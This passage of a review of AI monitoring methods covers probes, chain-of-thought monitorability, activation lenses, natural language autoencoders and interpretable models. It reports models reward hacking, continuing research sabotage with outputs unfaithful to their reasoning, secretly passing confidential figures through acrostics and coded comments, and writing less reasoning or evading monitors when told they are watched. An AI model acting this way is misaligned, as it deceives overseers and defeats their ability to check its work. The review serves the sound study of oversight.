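The layers only cover activity that someone has connected to them. Diario TI points out that OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active in the internal evaluations where the Hugging Face incident began. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, and in every internal setting where models use tools. Flagged cases from outside the company don't routinely go to OpenAI's reviewers, but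 business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

A check at each compaction is well timed for the office agent, because compaction is when its note about Fahrenheit disappears. But OpenAI's reviewer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. Losing a note is none of these, so an agent that reports 24 °C in good faith would probably pass.

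### Missed tool calls and stalled robots

Other researchers have built probes for ordinary mistakes. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) tried to predict, before an agent's next step, whether it needs a tool. They work at Barclays, a bank where an agent that answers from memory instead of looking up a price could cause an expensive trade.

They trained their probes on recorded tasks from an NVIDIA dataset. At each step, they ran the conversation so far through an open-weight model (GPT-OSS 20B or Gemma 3 27B) and averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens. They left out whatever the agent did next. Sparse autoencoders then turned the averages into features for the probes. The label was 1 if the dataset's reference solution called a tool at that step and 0 if it didn't.

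Another probe rates how risky the next tool call is. Looking something up counts as low risk, creating or writing something as medium, and logging in, sending messages out or running dangerous commands as high. The probe for whether a tool is needed gave a stronger and steadier signal. The risk probe's results depended more on how the risk categories were set up and on the test data.

A monitor can compare the first probe's score with the agent's plan and pause the agent if the score is high but the agent is about to answer without a tool. For the office agent, this might mean a warning just before it averages the readings without opening the file that lists each sensor's units. But the probe learned from what reference solutions did at similar steps, so the score may well be low if nothing in the agent's shortened history suggests that the units might differ.

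To judge such a probe, we need to know how often it raises false alarms as well as what share of missed tool calls it catches. Suppose an agent skips a tool it needed in 20 of 1,000 steps. A probe that catches 75% of these gives 15 useful warnings. If it also flags 10% of the other 980 steps, it gives 98 false ones. That many false alarms might be acceptable before a large trade, but they would frustrate someone who wants a quick answer about office temperatures.

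In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a probe for robots that needs no examples of failure. They used π₀.₅, an open model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. For a successful run of length *T*, they labelled each moment *t* with the fraction of the task still to go, 1 − *t/T*. They then trained a linear probe to predict that fraction from the model's activations.

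During a new run, the monitor compares the probe's estimate of the fraction of the task left with the average pace of successful runs. If successful runs take 40 seconds on average, a robot should have half the task left after 20 seconds. A probe reading of 0.8 at that point means the robot is behind by 0.3 of the task. The monitor raises an alarm if the lag exceeds a threshold.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured performance with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. The probe scored 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones, and ran between five and 20,000 times faster than monitors that use a separate large model. They describe this as equal to or better than competing monitors. However, one competitor, which also learned from 300 failed runs, scored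 0.930 at telling failed runs from successful ones in simulation.

A lag is a sensible warning sign for a robot that has dropped a cup and keeps grasping at air. It is less useful for a robot that puts the wrong cup in the box on schedule, because the monitor ignores runs that are on time or ahead. Silent errors in office agents often cause no lag either, as with the agent that had the Fahrenheit reading and finished its report as usual.

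### A working probe and what the model uses

A probe detects whatever separated the two groups of training examples, which may not be the property its builder intended. If every Fahrenheit reading in the training texts was above 50 and every Celsius reading below 40, the probe could get a perfect score by detecting large numbers. It would then also classify a humidity of 68% as a Fahrenheit reading.

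Even if a probe really detects Fahrenheit, it shows only that the activations contain that information. As with a labelled neuron, researchers have to change the activations and rerun the model to find out whether the model uses it. Tatsat and Shater switched off their most important features but reran only the probe. They note that this shows what the monitor depends on, but not what causes the agent to call a tool.

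A probe that relies on a correlation can be good enough for an alarm, even if it doesn't identify the cause. It becomes unreliable when the correlation stops holding, as it did when Google's probes moved from short prompts to long ones.

Changing the model is harder still, because the numbers in *h* mean different things in different networks. Suppose one network represents Fahrenheit as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1). A probe with *w* = (1, 0) outputs 1 for the first network and 0 for the second. If the second network's vectors have a different length, the probe won't run.

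Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, use angles to transfer a probe from one model to another. They run the same few hundred reference texts, called anchors, through both models, then describe each new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. If one anchor is about Fahrenheit, a new text about Fahrenheit should be at a small angle to it in both models, even if the raw activations differ. A probe trained on these angles in one model can be used on the other without new labels.

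On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance. At 85%, a probe that scored 0.90 on its original model would score about 0.84 on the new one. The loss varied a lot between datasets. The score fell only from 0.962 to 0.959 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often get wrong. Transfer sometimes failed even when the new model's activations clearly contained the property, so an operator who switches models still needs labelled examples to test the old probe.

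The Google and Anthropic systems look for misuse by people. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that neither deals with a model that misbehaves on its own. Optimising a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable.

### The same probe on a different server

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how often rounding differences between servers change a probe's classification. He trained 768 probes on three open-weight models to recognise spam and the sentiment of film reviews, then changed the number format and the batch size (how many texts the computer processes at once).

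The changes altered only 0.076% of verdicts when the probes read the prompt, and no probe's accuracy moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. When the probes read text that the model was generating, 2.8% of verdicts changed.

Most of these verdicts changed because the model generated different text, since a tiny rounding difference can lead it to choose another word. In a 16-bit format that many servers use, changing the batch size altered a quarter of the texts by the twentieth token. Where the tokens differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with between 0.12% and 0.15% where they matched. An investigator who recomputes activations from the recorded tokens should therefore get nearly the same verdicts.

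Looking only at accuracy would have missed much of this, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. A probe can be equally accurate on two servers and still flag different runs, which matters to an operator who has to explain why she stopped a particular agent.

### Probes that people can read

The weights of an ordinary probe are no easier to interpret than the activations. An operator can see that activation 4,071 has a weight of 0.02, but that doesn't help her explain an alarm. Sparse autoencoders can help, because people can often describe each feature they produce. If a probe built on these features depended on the ones for temperature scales and American cities, the operator could judge whether that was reasonable.

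Autoencoder features don't consistently give better predictions, however. Tatsat and Shater found that a probe on the raw activations predicted tool use more accurately than their feature-based probe. They kept the features because a bank has to be able to audit its alarms. The autoencoder also takes up memory and computing time, which reduces the main advantage of a probe.

In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) try to make the whole decision readable while using little compute. Their system reduces each feature to a yes or no, such as whether it was active anywhere in the text, and combines a few of these answers with AND, OR, NOT and XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. A rule for the office agent might be "Fahrenheit AND Celsius AND NOT conversion". XOR lets the system express rules that a linear probe can't. If the alarm should go off only when exactly one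 of two features is active, a linear probe has to give both features positive weights, but then its score is even higher when both are active.

Across 24 tasks on Gemma 2 9B, the rules used 3.8 features on average and were right 80.49% of the time. Probes that could use all 16,000 or so features of an autoencoder at one layer reached 81.66%. This comparison slightly favors the rules, because they could use every layer and every token. When limited to the same layer and last token as those probes, the rules were 7.64 percentage points less accurate than the probes. The best probe on raw activations was also more accurate than the rules, but it didn't provide a human-readable rule.

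An accuracy of 80% is also far too low for detecting rare events. If the rules misclassified 20% of real cases and 20% of harmless items, then in a million items with 100 real cases, they would flag about 80 of the real cases and about 200,000 harmless items.

Readable rules help a builder find mistakes before deploying the probe. Spanioli and David report that their rules exposed dataset shortcuts that would have been hard to see with an ordinary probe. The operator whose Fahrenheit probe had learned to detect large numbers could see this in the rule and add humidity readings to her training examples.

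## Reading a model's reasoning in words

Someone reading a model's chain of thought doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for, as the builder of a probe does. If the office agent writes "sensor 7 gives 68, which must be Fahrenheit", a reader learns that the agent took the reading to be in Fahrenheit, without having trained a probe to detect this. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, presents such text as a change to the black-box problem, because people can now see some of the steps between a question and its answer.

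### Internal state or output

A chain of thought is both output and part of the model's internal state. The model generates it one token at a time, exactly as it generates the final answer, and an observer can record it. Later tokens also depend on it, which makes it part of the internal state.

An operator can test how much an agent depends on its written reasoning. She can stop the agent after the sentence about sensor 7, delete the sentence and let the agent continue. If the mean changes from 20 °C to 24 °C, the agent was relying on the text. If the mean stays at 20 °C, the model probably did the conversion in its activations and relied little on the sentence.

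*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper by about 40 researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, points out that training also treats the written reasoning much like activations. Reinforcement learning rewards the final answer and normally ignores how the model got there. The paper concludes that the reasoning can therefore contain things the model has been trained to keep out of its answers, such as a plan to cheat.

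The text carries far less information than the activations, so even a completely honest chain of thought leaves most of the computation out.

### Why a model might write its reasoning down

We can expect useful reasoning in the text if the model can't do the task without writing, or if it tends to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

The argument from need rests on the fact that a transformer can send information back to its earlier layers only as tokens. Suppose a calculation has 200 steps, each step needs the result of the one before, and each takes one layer. A model with 80 layers needs at least three passes, so it has to write something down at least twice before it finishes.

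A model's written reasoning may not be readable to people. A model could in principle use "banana" to mean "carry the one". Because models learn from human text, they use words roughly as people do by default, but earlier experiments showed that training on results alone can make a model's language drift from readable English.

Models also need to write out less of their reasoning as they get better at reasoning within a single forward pass, and models that reason in vectors instead of text could have no need to write it out at all. Some harmful actions require little reasoning, such as an agent deleting a database with one short command.

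Even when a model has to write out some of its reasoning, it may be able to leave out the incriminating part. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on OpenAI's latest model, compares this to planning a revolution with a notebook that the secret police will read. The planner can still use the notebook for harmless-looking details, such as train times and the price of eggs.

The tendency to write is easier to lose. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists several ways this could happen:

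- A model learns, from its training or its prompt, that someone is reading its reasoning.
- Developers penalise long reasoning to save money, and the model drops steps that a monitor needed.
- Developers grade the reasoning itself, for example for its style or for offensive content, so the model learns to write what the grader likes.
- Developers grade only the answers, but the same weights produce the reasoning, so it gradually takes on the same polish.
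- Developers use a monitor to find and fix training tasks that models can cheat on. Over many training runs, the kinds of cheating that survive are the ones the monitor misses.

This tendency is very useful while it lasts. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o, a weaker model, read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini during coding tasks. They were looking for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Models that cheat have written things as blunt as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

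### The hint test

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes what led the model to its answer. Nobody can check this directly, because that would require comparing the text with a full explanation of the model's computation. Researchers instead introduce a known influence on the answer and check whether it appears in the text.

The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, and the model answers B. She then asks it again with a hint, perhaps a line saying that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. A faithful chain of thought would mention the professor, while an unfaithful one might argue for C as if the model had reached that answer without the hint.

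When Anthropic ran this kind of test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in about 39%.

Chance complicates the scoring, because models sample tokens at random. Suppose a model picks C in 10% of runs without the hint and 60% with it. In 100 runs with the hint, about 60 would end in C, but about ten of those would probably have ended there anyway, and in those ten, reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may be accurate. Even a perfectly faithful model might therefore mention the hint in only 50 of the 60. OpenAI's version of the test excludes results where the hint has a detectable effect on fewer than 10% of the examples.

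The test also gives little evidence about when a model needs to write out its reasoning. A model doesn't have to write anything to pick C on a professor's word, so the 25% measures only how readily Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such influences. It doesn't show that the model could hide a 200-step calculation.

For this reason, some researchers have moved from faithfulness to monitorability, or whether the text helps someone catch what they need to catch. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model rate each text on legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These ratings take little effort to produce, but a made-up argument could score well on both.

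*Monitoring Monitorability* instead checks the monitor's verdicts against known facts. Some of its tests plant hints. In others, the monitor has to identify which steps the model took on a problem with only a few possible solutions, or determine whether the output has some measurable property, such as a hack in the code.

None of this protects against an honest mistake. Suppose the agent that lost its note about Fahrenheit writes: "All twelve sensors report in Celsius. Eleven read 20 and one reads 68, so the mean is 24." The text is legible, complete and faithful, but wrong. A careful reader might still question the 68, which would not have appeared if the agent had written only "computing the mean".

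A model can also reason openly and then give an output that doesn't match, in which case the chain of thought is the better evidence. In an Anthropic test, Claude Mythos Preview took over runs that already contained small acts of sabotage against research. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, it actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, and when it did, its outputs were much more likely to be unfaithful to its reasoning.

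### GPT-6 Astra writes less

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable", more so when they reasoned for longer, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability much. A developer could gain some monitorability by running a smaller model with more reasoning, though this takes more computing power for the same ability.

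Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial decrease compared with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave one monitor only the chain of thought, another only the actions and outputs, and a third everything. It scored them with a measure called g-mean²:

$$g^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is the monitor's recall, and TNR is the share of benign runs it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and leaves 80% of benign runs unflagged scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 0 because its TNR is 0.

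When the monitor was given only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. The main cause is that Astra's chains of thought are shorter, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared texts of the same length, much of the gap disappeared for the longer ones.

The gap did not close everywhere. One set of health questions worked like the hint test, with a hint that matters in practice, a patient's opinion in the prompt. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical argument.

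One test helps explain why the monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Both models secretly passed on the same confidential figures, but Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments. OpenAI concluded that Astra was worse at hiding the violation but had no less intent to hide it.

OpenAI and AISI, the British institute, also measured abilities that could make the text less trustworthy:

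| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about how to write its reasoning, in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows such instructions (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor of the reasoning caught, after OpenAI told the model to evade it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

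The instructions in the first two rows include using only lowercase letters and avoiding certain words. In one example, the experimenters asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and it still got the answer right. Nothing in that text could have helped Astra answer the question, so the text was purely an output.

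AISI warned that the 30.9-minute figure might be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. But OpenAI's own tests without reasoning also support the finding, and having seen the problems wouldn't explain the rise in control over the text.

In another experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server. When nobody mentioned a monitor, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When Astra was told that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but wasn't asked to hide anything, that monitor caught substantially fewer. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and some successful attacks had no chain of thought. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

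The most encouraging result concerns long calculations. OpenAI asked both models to secretly solve a maths problem while doing a programming job. Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve each problem. It could do so alongside the job, but the monitor detected it every time. So the argument from need still holds for tasks this long, at least when the monitor has been told to look for stray mathematics.

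AISI also complained about access to the reasoning. Outside users normally get a summary instead of the raw text, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. AISI found the raw text more compressed than Sol's, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

### Why the decline may continue

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that the company's main bet for checking its models was chain-of-thought monitoring. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the reasoning from users mainly so that nobody would be tempted to train it to look nice. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, now says that OpenAI's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and gives three causes:

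- Models now reason while they talk to people, work with other AIs and use tools. Developers have to supervise much of that communication, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on text, makes models smarter even when they write no reasoning.

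The second and third causes come with greater ability, so they would be hard to reverse. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, and quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over that reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that ability probably isn't the whole explanation. Its author would have expected a model with Astra's general abilities to solve five-to-nine-minute problems without writing out its reasoning, but AISI measured about 31 minutes. OpenAI also reported in March that reinforcement learning makes models worse at controlling their reasoning, yet Astra's control increased during that training. The commentary suggests other possible causes, including training data that now contains many discussions of how laboratories monitor chains of thought.

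The disagreement matters because if something specific to Astra's training caused the extra drop, OpenAI could find and undo it. Otherwise, the next model will probably be harder to monitor again. OpenAI is still investigating, and has said it will not accept further decline beyond a limit it has not specified, unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned.

There is less evidence on Anthropic's models, but some of it is similar. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its extended thinking, the company's term for a chain of thought. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes its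 behaviour in real use harder to predict. Testers would learn less if the model had such a suspicion and didn't write it down.

### The Jacobian lens

If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, a monitor has to get the words from another source. Pachocki wants to combine chains of thought with activation monitoring. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 turn activations directly into text.

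The Jacobian lens, from July, takes one activation vector from the middle of the network and returns a ranked list of words. It describes the vector by its average effect on what the model says. Suppose a researcher slightly raises one number in the vector and measures how much the score of each possible output word changes. If she does this for every number, she gets a grid of rates of change, which mathematicians call a Jacobian. She then averages the grids from many different texts into a single grid *J*. The reading for word *i* is

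$$r_i = \sum_k J_{ik}\,h_k$$

where *h* is the activation vector. For example, take a vector with only two numbers, *h* = (2, 1):

| Word | Row of *J* | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fahrenheit | (0.9, 0.3) | 2.1 |
| Celsius | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.6 |
| cat | (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.3 |

The lens would rank "Fahrenheit" first, even if the model never writes the word. The researchers found that the readings form a small, changing set of unspoken words that don't merely repeat the input or predict the next token.

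The researchers tested the method by changing the activations and observing the effects. They call the part of the activations that the lens picks out the J-space. Anthropic reports that patterns in the J-space affect the model's answers in reasoning tasks, even though they are smaller than other patterns in the network. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space, it still chatted normally but lost its more demanding abilities. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and cautions that none of this shows whether Claude has experiences.

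Because the lens relies on an average over texts, it can miss effects or show ones that are absent from the current run. If a direction in the activations makes "Fahrenheit" more likely in half of all texts and less likely in the other half, the effects cancel and the lens shows nothing. The lens will also show "Fahrenheit" for a direction that usually promotes the word, even if that direction does something else in the current run.

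A list of words also leaves out how they relate. "Sensor", "Fahrenheit" and "convert" could mean that the model is about to convert the reading, or that it has determined there is no need to. A reader will connect the words into a sentence, which may be wrong.

The J-space plays little part in much of what a model does, such as speaking fluently or recalling simple facts. An error in those processes might never show up in the list.

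### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder produces whole sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) motivates the method by explaining that earlier tools such as sparse autoencoders taught researchers a lot, but their outputs still needed interpreting.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build each one from two language models. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to work out the original vector. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector *ĥ* is close to the original *h*, which one can measure as

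$$E = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

Nobody has to supply the right descriptions, because if the text leaves out something important about the vector, the reconstructor will get that part wrong and the pair will receive a lower reward. This is a bit like checking a translation by having someone else translate it back.

Rebuilding the vector is therefore a built-in test, but it rewards the pair for reproducing numbers, whether or not the text is true. Suppose *h* has a squared length of 100, and the fact that one reading is in Fahrenheit contributes a single number, +1. The verbalizer writes a paragraph about an agent averaging office temperatures, all in Celsius. The reconstructor gets everything right except that number, which it sets to −1. The squared error is (1 − (−1))² = 4, so by this measure the pair has recovered 96% of the vector, even though the paragraph misses the Fahrenheit reading,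 the only thing the operator wanted to know about.

The verbalizer is also a language model, so it tends to fill gaps. If the vector shows that the text is about office temperatures, the verbalizer can fill in the rest from what such texts usually contain. Because the two models train together, they could also develop a shared code in which an odd phrase stands for something a human reader would never guess.

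A more practical test is whether the descriptions help someone investigate a model. In an automated benchmark, software agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that agents with access to the descriptions did better than those with other tools, and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data. An investigator can check a lead in other ways before acting on it, so a few false descriptions only waste some of her time, but an operator who has to stop an agent within seconds has no time to check.

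The researchers released their training code and trained autoencoders for popular open models. An operator who runs one of these models could use its autoencoder to get a description at the step where the agent computes its mean. The operator would first need to test the autoencoder on planted errors, as with any decoder.

### Asking the model

The easiest way to get a description of a model's internal state is to ask the model. But the reply is itself an output, and a model trained on human writing can produce convincing descriptions of thoughts whether or not it has any access to its own activations.

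Anthropic designed an experiment in 2025 to tell these apart. The researchers first found the pattern of activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, by comparing prompts with and without the concept. They then added this pattern to the model's activations while it answered an unrelated prompt, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. The concept appeared nowhere in the text, so the model couldn't have identified it by reading.

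Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, but they detected and named the concept only about one time in five, even with the injection at its most effective strength and layer. Guessing would succeed far less often, because there are so many concepts a model could name.

False alarms matter as much as detections, because a model that always reported noticing something would have a perfect detection rate. Follow-up work in 2026 on open-weight models found moderate detection rates with no false alarms. Detection rose considerably when the researchers suppressed the activations behind the models' tendency to refuse requests, which suggests the models could detect more than they normally reported.

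A model that raises no false alarms in a short test may still raise many in use. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 trials without one. As with probes, even a 3% rate would cause false alarms to outnumber genuine reports if real disturbances were rare.

An injected concept is also unusually easy to notice, because the researchers add a strong, foreign pattern to an ordinary computation. The office agent that has lost its note has nothing foreign in its activations. If asked whether anything seems wrong, it may well answer no, and that could be an accurate report of its internal state.

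## Models and agents built to have readable intermediate states

Researchers use probes, lenses and autoencoders to interpret the activations of a finished model. The alternative is to build a model in which some parts have a fixed meaning from the start, so that an operator can read them without a separate decoder. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for this approach.

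### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, was writing about models that help decide who gets bail, parole or a loan. A common practice was to use a black box and train a second, simpler model to explain it. Her argument against this runs roughly as follows:

1. The second model is an approximation. If it always agreed with the black box, nobody would need the black box. If it agrees 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader doesn't know which.
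2. Even when the predictions agree, the two models may reach them from different inputs, so the explanation can mislead.
3. On structured data, meaning tables whose columns already stand for something (age, number of arrests), interpretable models are often about as accurate as black boxes.
4. In high-stakes decisions, a flawed model costs more than the extra work of building an interpretable one.
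5. People should therefore use interpretable models for these decisions.

Rudin's example for the second premise is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. She replied that COMPAS might use only age, criminal history and other inputs that correlate with race. In that case, a model that uses race could approximate the scores fairly well without describing how COMPAS produces them.

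For the third premise, she reports that on data from Broward County, Florida, three rules did about as well as COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS surveys will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs.

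Rudin also gave a reason to expect simple models to do well. A finite dataset usually allows many different models that are nearly as accurate as the best one, and a large, varied set of models probably includes a simple one. This argument is plausible but doesn't guarantee that a simple, accurate model exists, and finding one can be computationally very hard.

The fourth premise matters because, as the companion paper *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out, machine learning developed mostly for tasks where a few mistakes hardly matter, such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements.

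The first premise doesn't apply to every method of inspection. A researcher who switches off a neuron and reruns the network is testing the network itself, not a second model. But the premise does apply to the label she gives the neuron, because the label only approximates what the neuron does.

The main objection to applying the argument to language models is that the third premise concerns structured data. A single pixel or token means little alone, and nobody has written a short list of rules that can hold a conversation. Rudin replied that each field needs its own definition of interpretability. For images, she started from how experts explain their judgements, often by pointing to part of a picture and comparing it with something familiar.

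She described networks that classify birds this way. During training, each network picks out parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new picture, it compares parts of the picture with the prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. These networks were roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

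This is a good but partial answer for images. A person can read the sum, but a neural network still computes the similarities, and it is hard to check why it rates two heads as similar. Rudin's reply doesn't extend to language. She suggested that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Most uses of a large language model would satisfy that rule today.

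### Additive models

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model, which needed no separate explanation, and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on the data.

An additive model has the form

$$\text{prediction} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

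Each function *f* can be any curve, but it depends on only one input, so a person can plot it and read its value for any case. For example, a model might predict how much heat an office will need tomorrow, starting from a base of 200 kilowatt-hours:

| Input | Correct value | Contribution | Value after a fault | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature | 5 | +90 | 41 | −150 |
| People in the office | 40 | −30 | 40 | −30 |
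| Day of the week | Tuesday | +10 | Tuesday | +10 |
| **Total, with the base of 200** | | **270** | | **30** |

The fault is that the weather service has switched to Fahrenheit, so 5 °C arrives as 41. An engineer who sees only the total of 30 might assume the office will be closed. If she looks at the separate terms, she will see that the model is subtracting 150 for warm weather in January.

The model can't represent an input whose effect depends on another input. An open window wastes far more heat at −10 °C than at 15 °C, so no single curve for windows will be right. The builder can add a term *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂) and plot it as a coloured grid, but 20 inputs have 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The terms also describe the model, not necessarily the building. If the office is always full on Tuesdays, the fitting procedure can assign the same effect to either the day or the number of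 people.

### Concept bottlenecks

An additive model is readable only if its inputs mean something, which rules out raw pixels and text. A concept bottleneck model handles such inputs by first predicting a list of named concepts from them, then predicting the answer from those concepts alone.

Consider a model that reads a temperature sensor's log and maintenance notes and decides whether to switch off the heating because the room is too hot. It first estimates the probability of three concepts: the reading is much higher than the others (*h*), the sensor is next to a heat source (*n*), and it reports in Fahrenheit (*f*). It then computes

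$$z = 4h - 2n - 5f - 1, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and switches off the heating if *p* is above 0.7.

Sensor 7 reports 68 while the others report 20. The first stage gives *h* = 0.95, *n* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.1, so *z* is 2.1 and *p* is 0.89. Before the heating goes off, the building manager looks at the concepts. She sees that the model gives Fahrenheit a low probability, but she installed the sensor and knows it reports in Fahrenheit, so she changes *f* to 1. This lowers *z* to −2.4 and *p* to 0.08, and the heating stays on. She doesn't need to know anything about the network in the first stage to make this correction.

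This works only if the score for Fahrenheit means what its name suggests. Leakage occurs when a concept score also carries information about something other than the named concept. Suppose the model should keep the heating on during a frost but has no concept for frost. Training could teach the first stage to output *f* = 0.4 instead of 0.1 on frosty days. Both scores round to "not Fahrenheit", so the concept still looks accurate, but *p* falls from 0.89 to 0.65 and the heating stays on.

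One frosty day, the manager sees a score of 0.4 for a sensor that she knows reports in Celsius, so she correctly sets *f* to 0. But this also erases the hidden information about frost, so *p* rises to 0.93 and the heating turns off.

The risk depends partly on how the developer trains the two stages. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) distinguishes these methods:

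- **Independent:** the second stage learns from the true concept labels.
- **Sequential:** the developer trains the first stage, then trains the second on its predictions.
- **Joint:** both stages learn together, so errors in the final answer also change the concept scores.

Joint training directly rewards the first stage for encoding useful hidden information in the scores. With sequential training, the second stage can still learn to use whatever extra information the probabilities happen to contain. Independent training avoids this because it trains the second stage on the true labels, which are only 0 or 1.

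In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), the formal condition for leakage about the answer is

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The predicted score *Ĉᵢ* leaks information about the answer *Y* if it reveals more about *Y* than the true concept *Cᵢ* does.

Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so ordinary tests can miss it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly predicts "male" by encoding a basketball team's name in its score for "young". One test is to keep only the concepts least related to the answer and check whether their predicted scores still predict the answer better than their true labels do.

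A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage of information about the answer in one training run for each of four designs. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, two more flexible designs scored about 0.1, and a design called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM's score was low because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts, so correcting a concept might not change the answer.

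Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that ordinary training doesn't require a concept's score to contain information about that concept alone. They add a penalty for any other information in the score. A developer could also round every score to 0 or 1. But these remedies can reduce accuracy because, as *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a strict bottleneck may discard useful information that the list of concepts doesn't cover. The manager's model would be safer to correct if someone had thought to include a concept for frost.

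The intermediate state can also be text. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), one model writes several captions for an image, and a separately trained classifier takes only those captions as input. *Chat-CBM* (2025) lets a user correct, add or remove concepts in ordinary language.

### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

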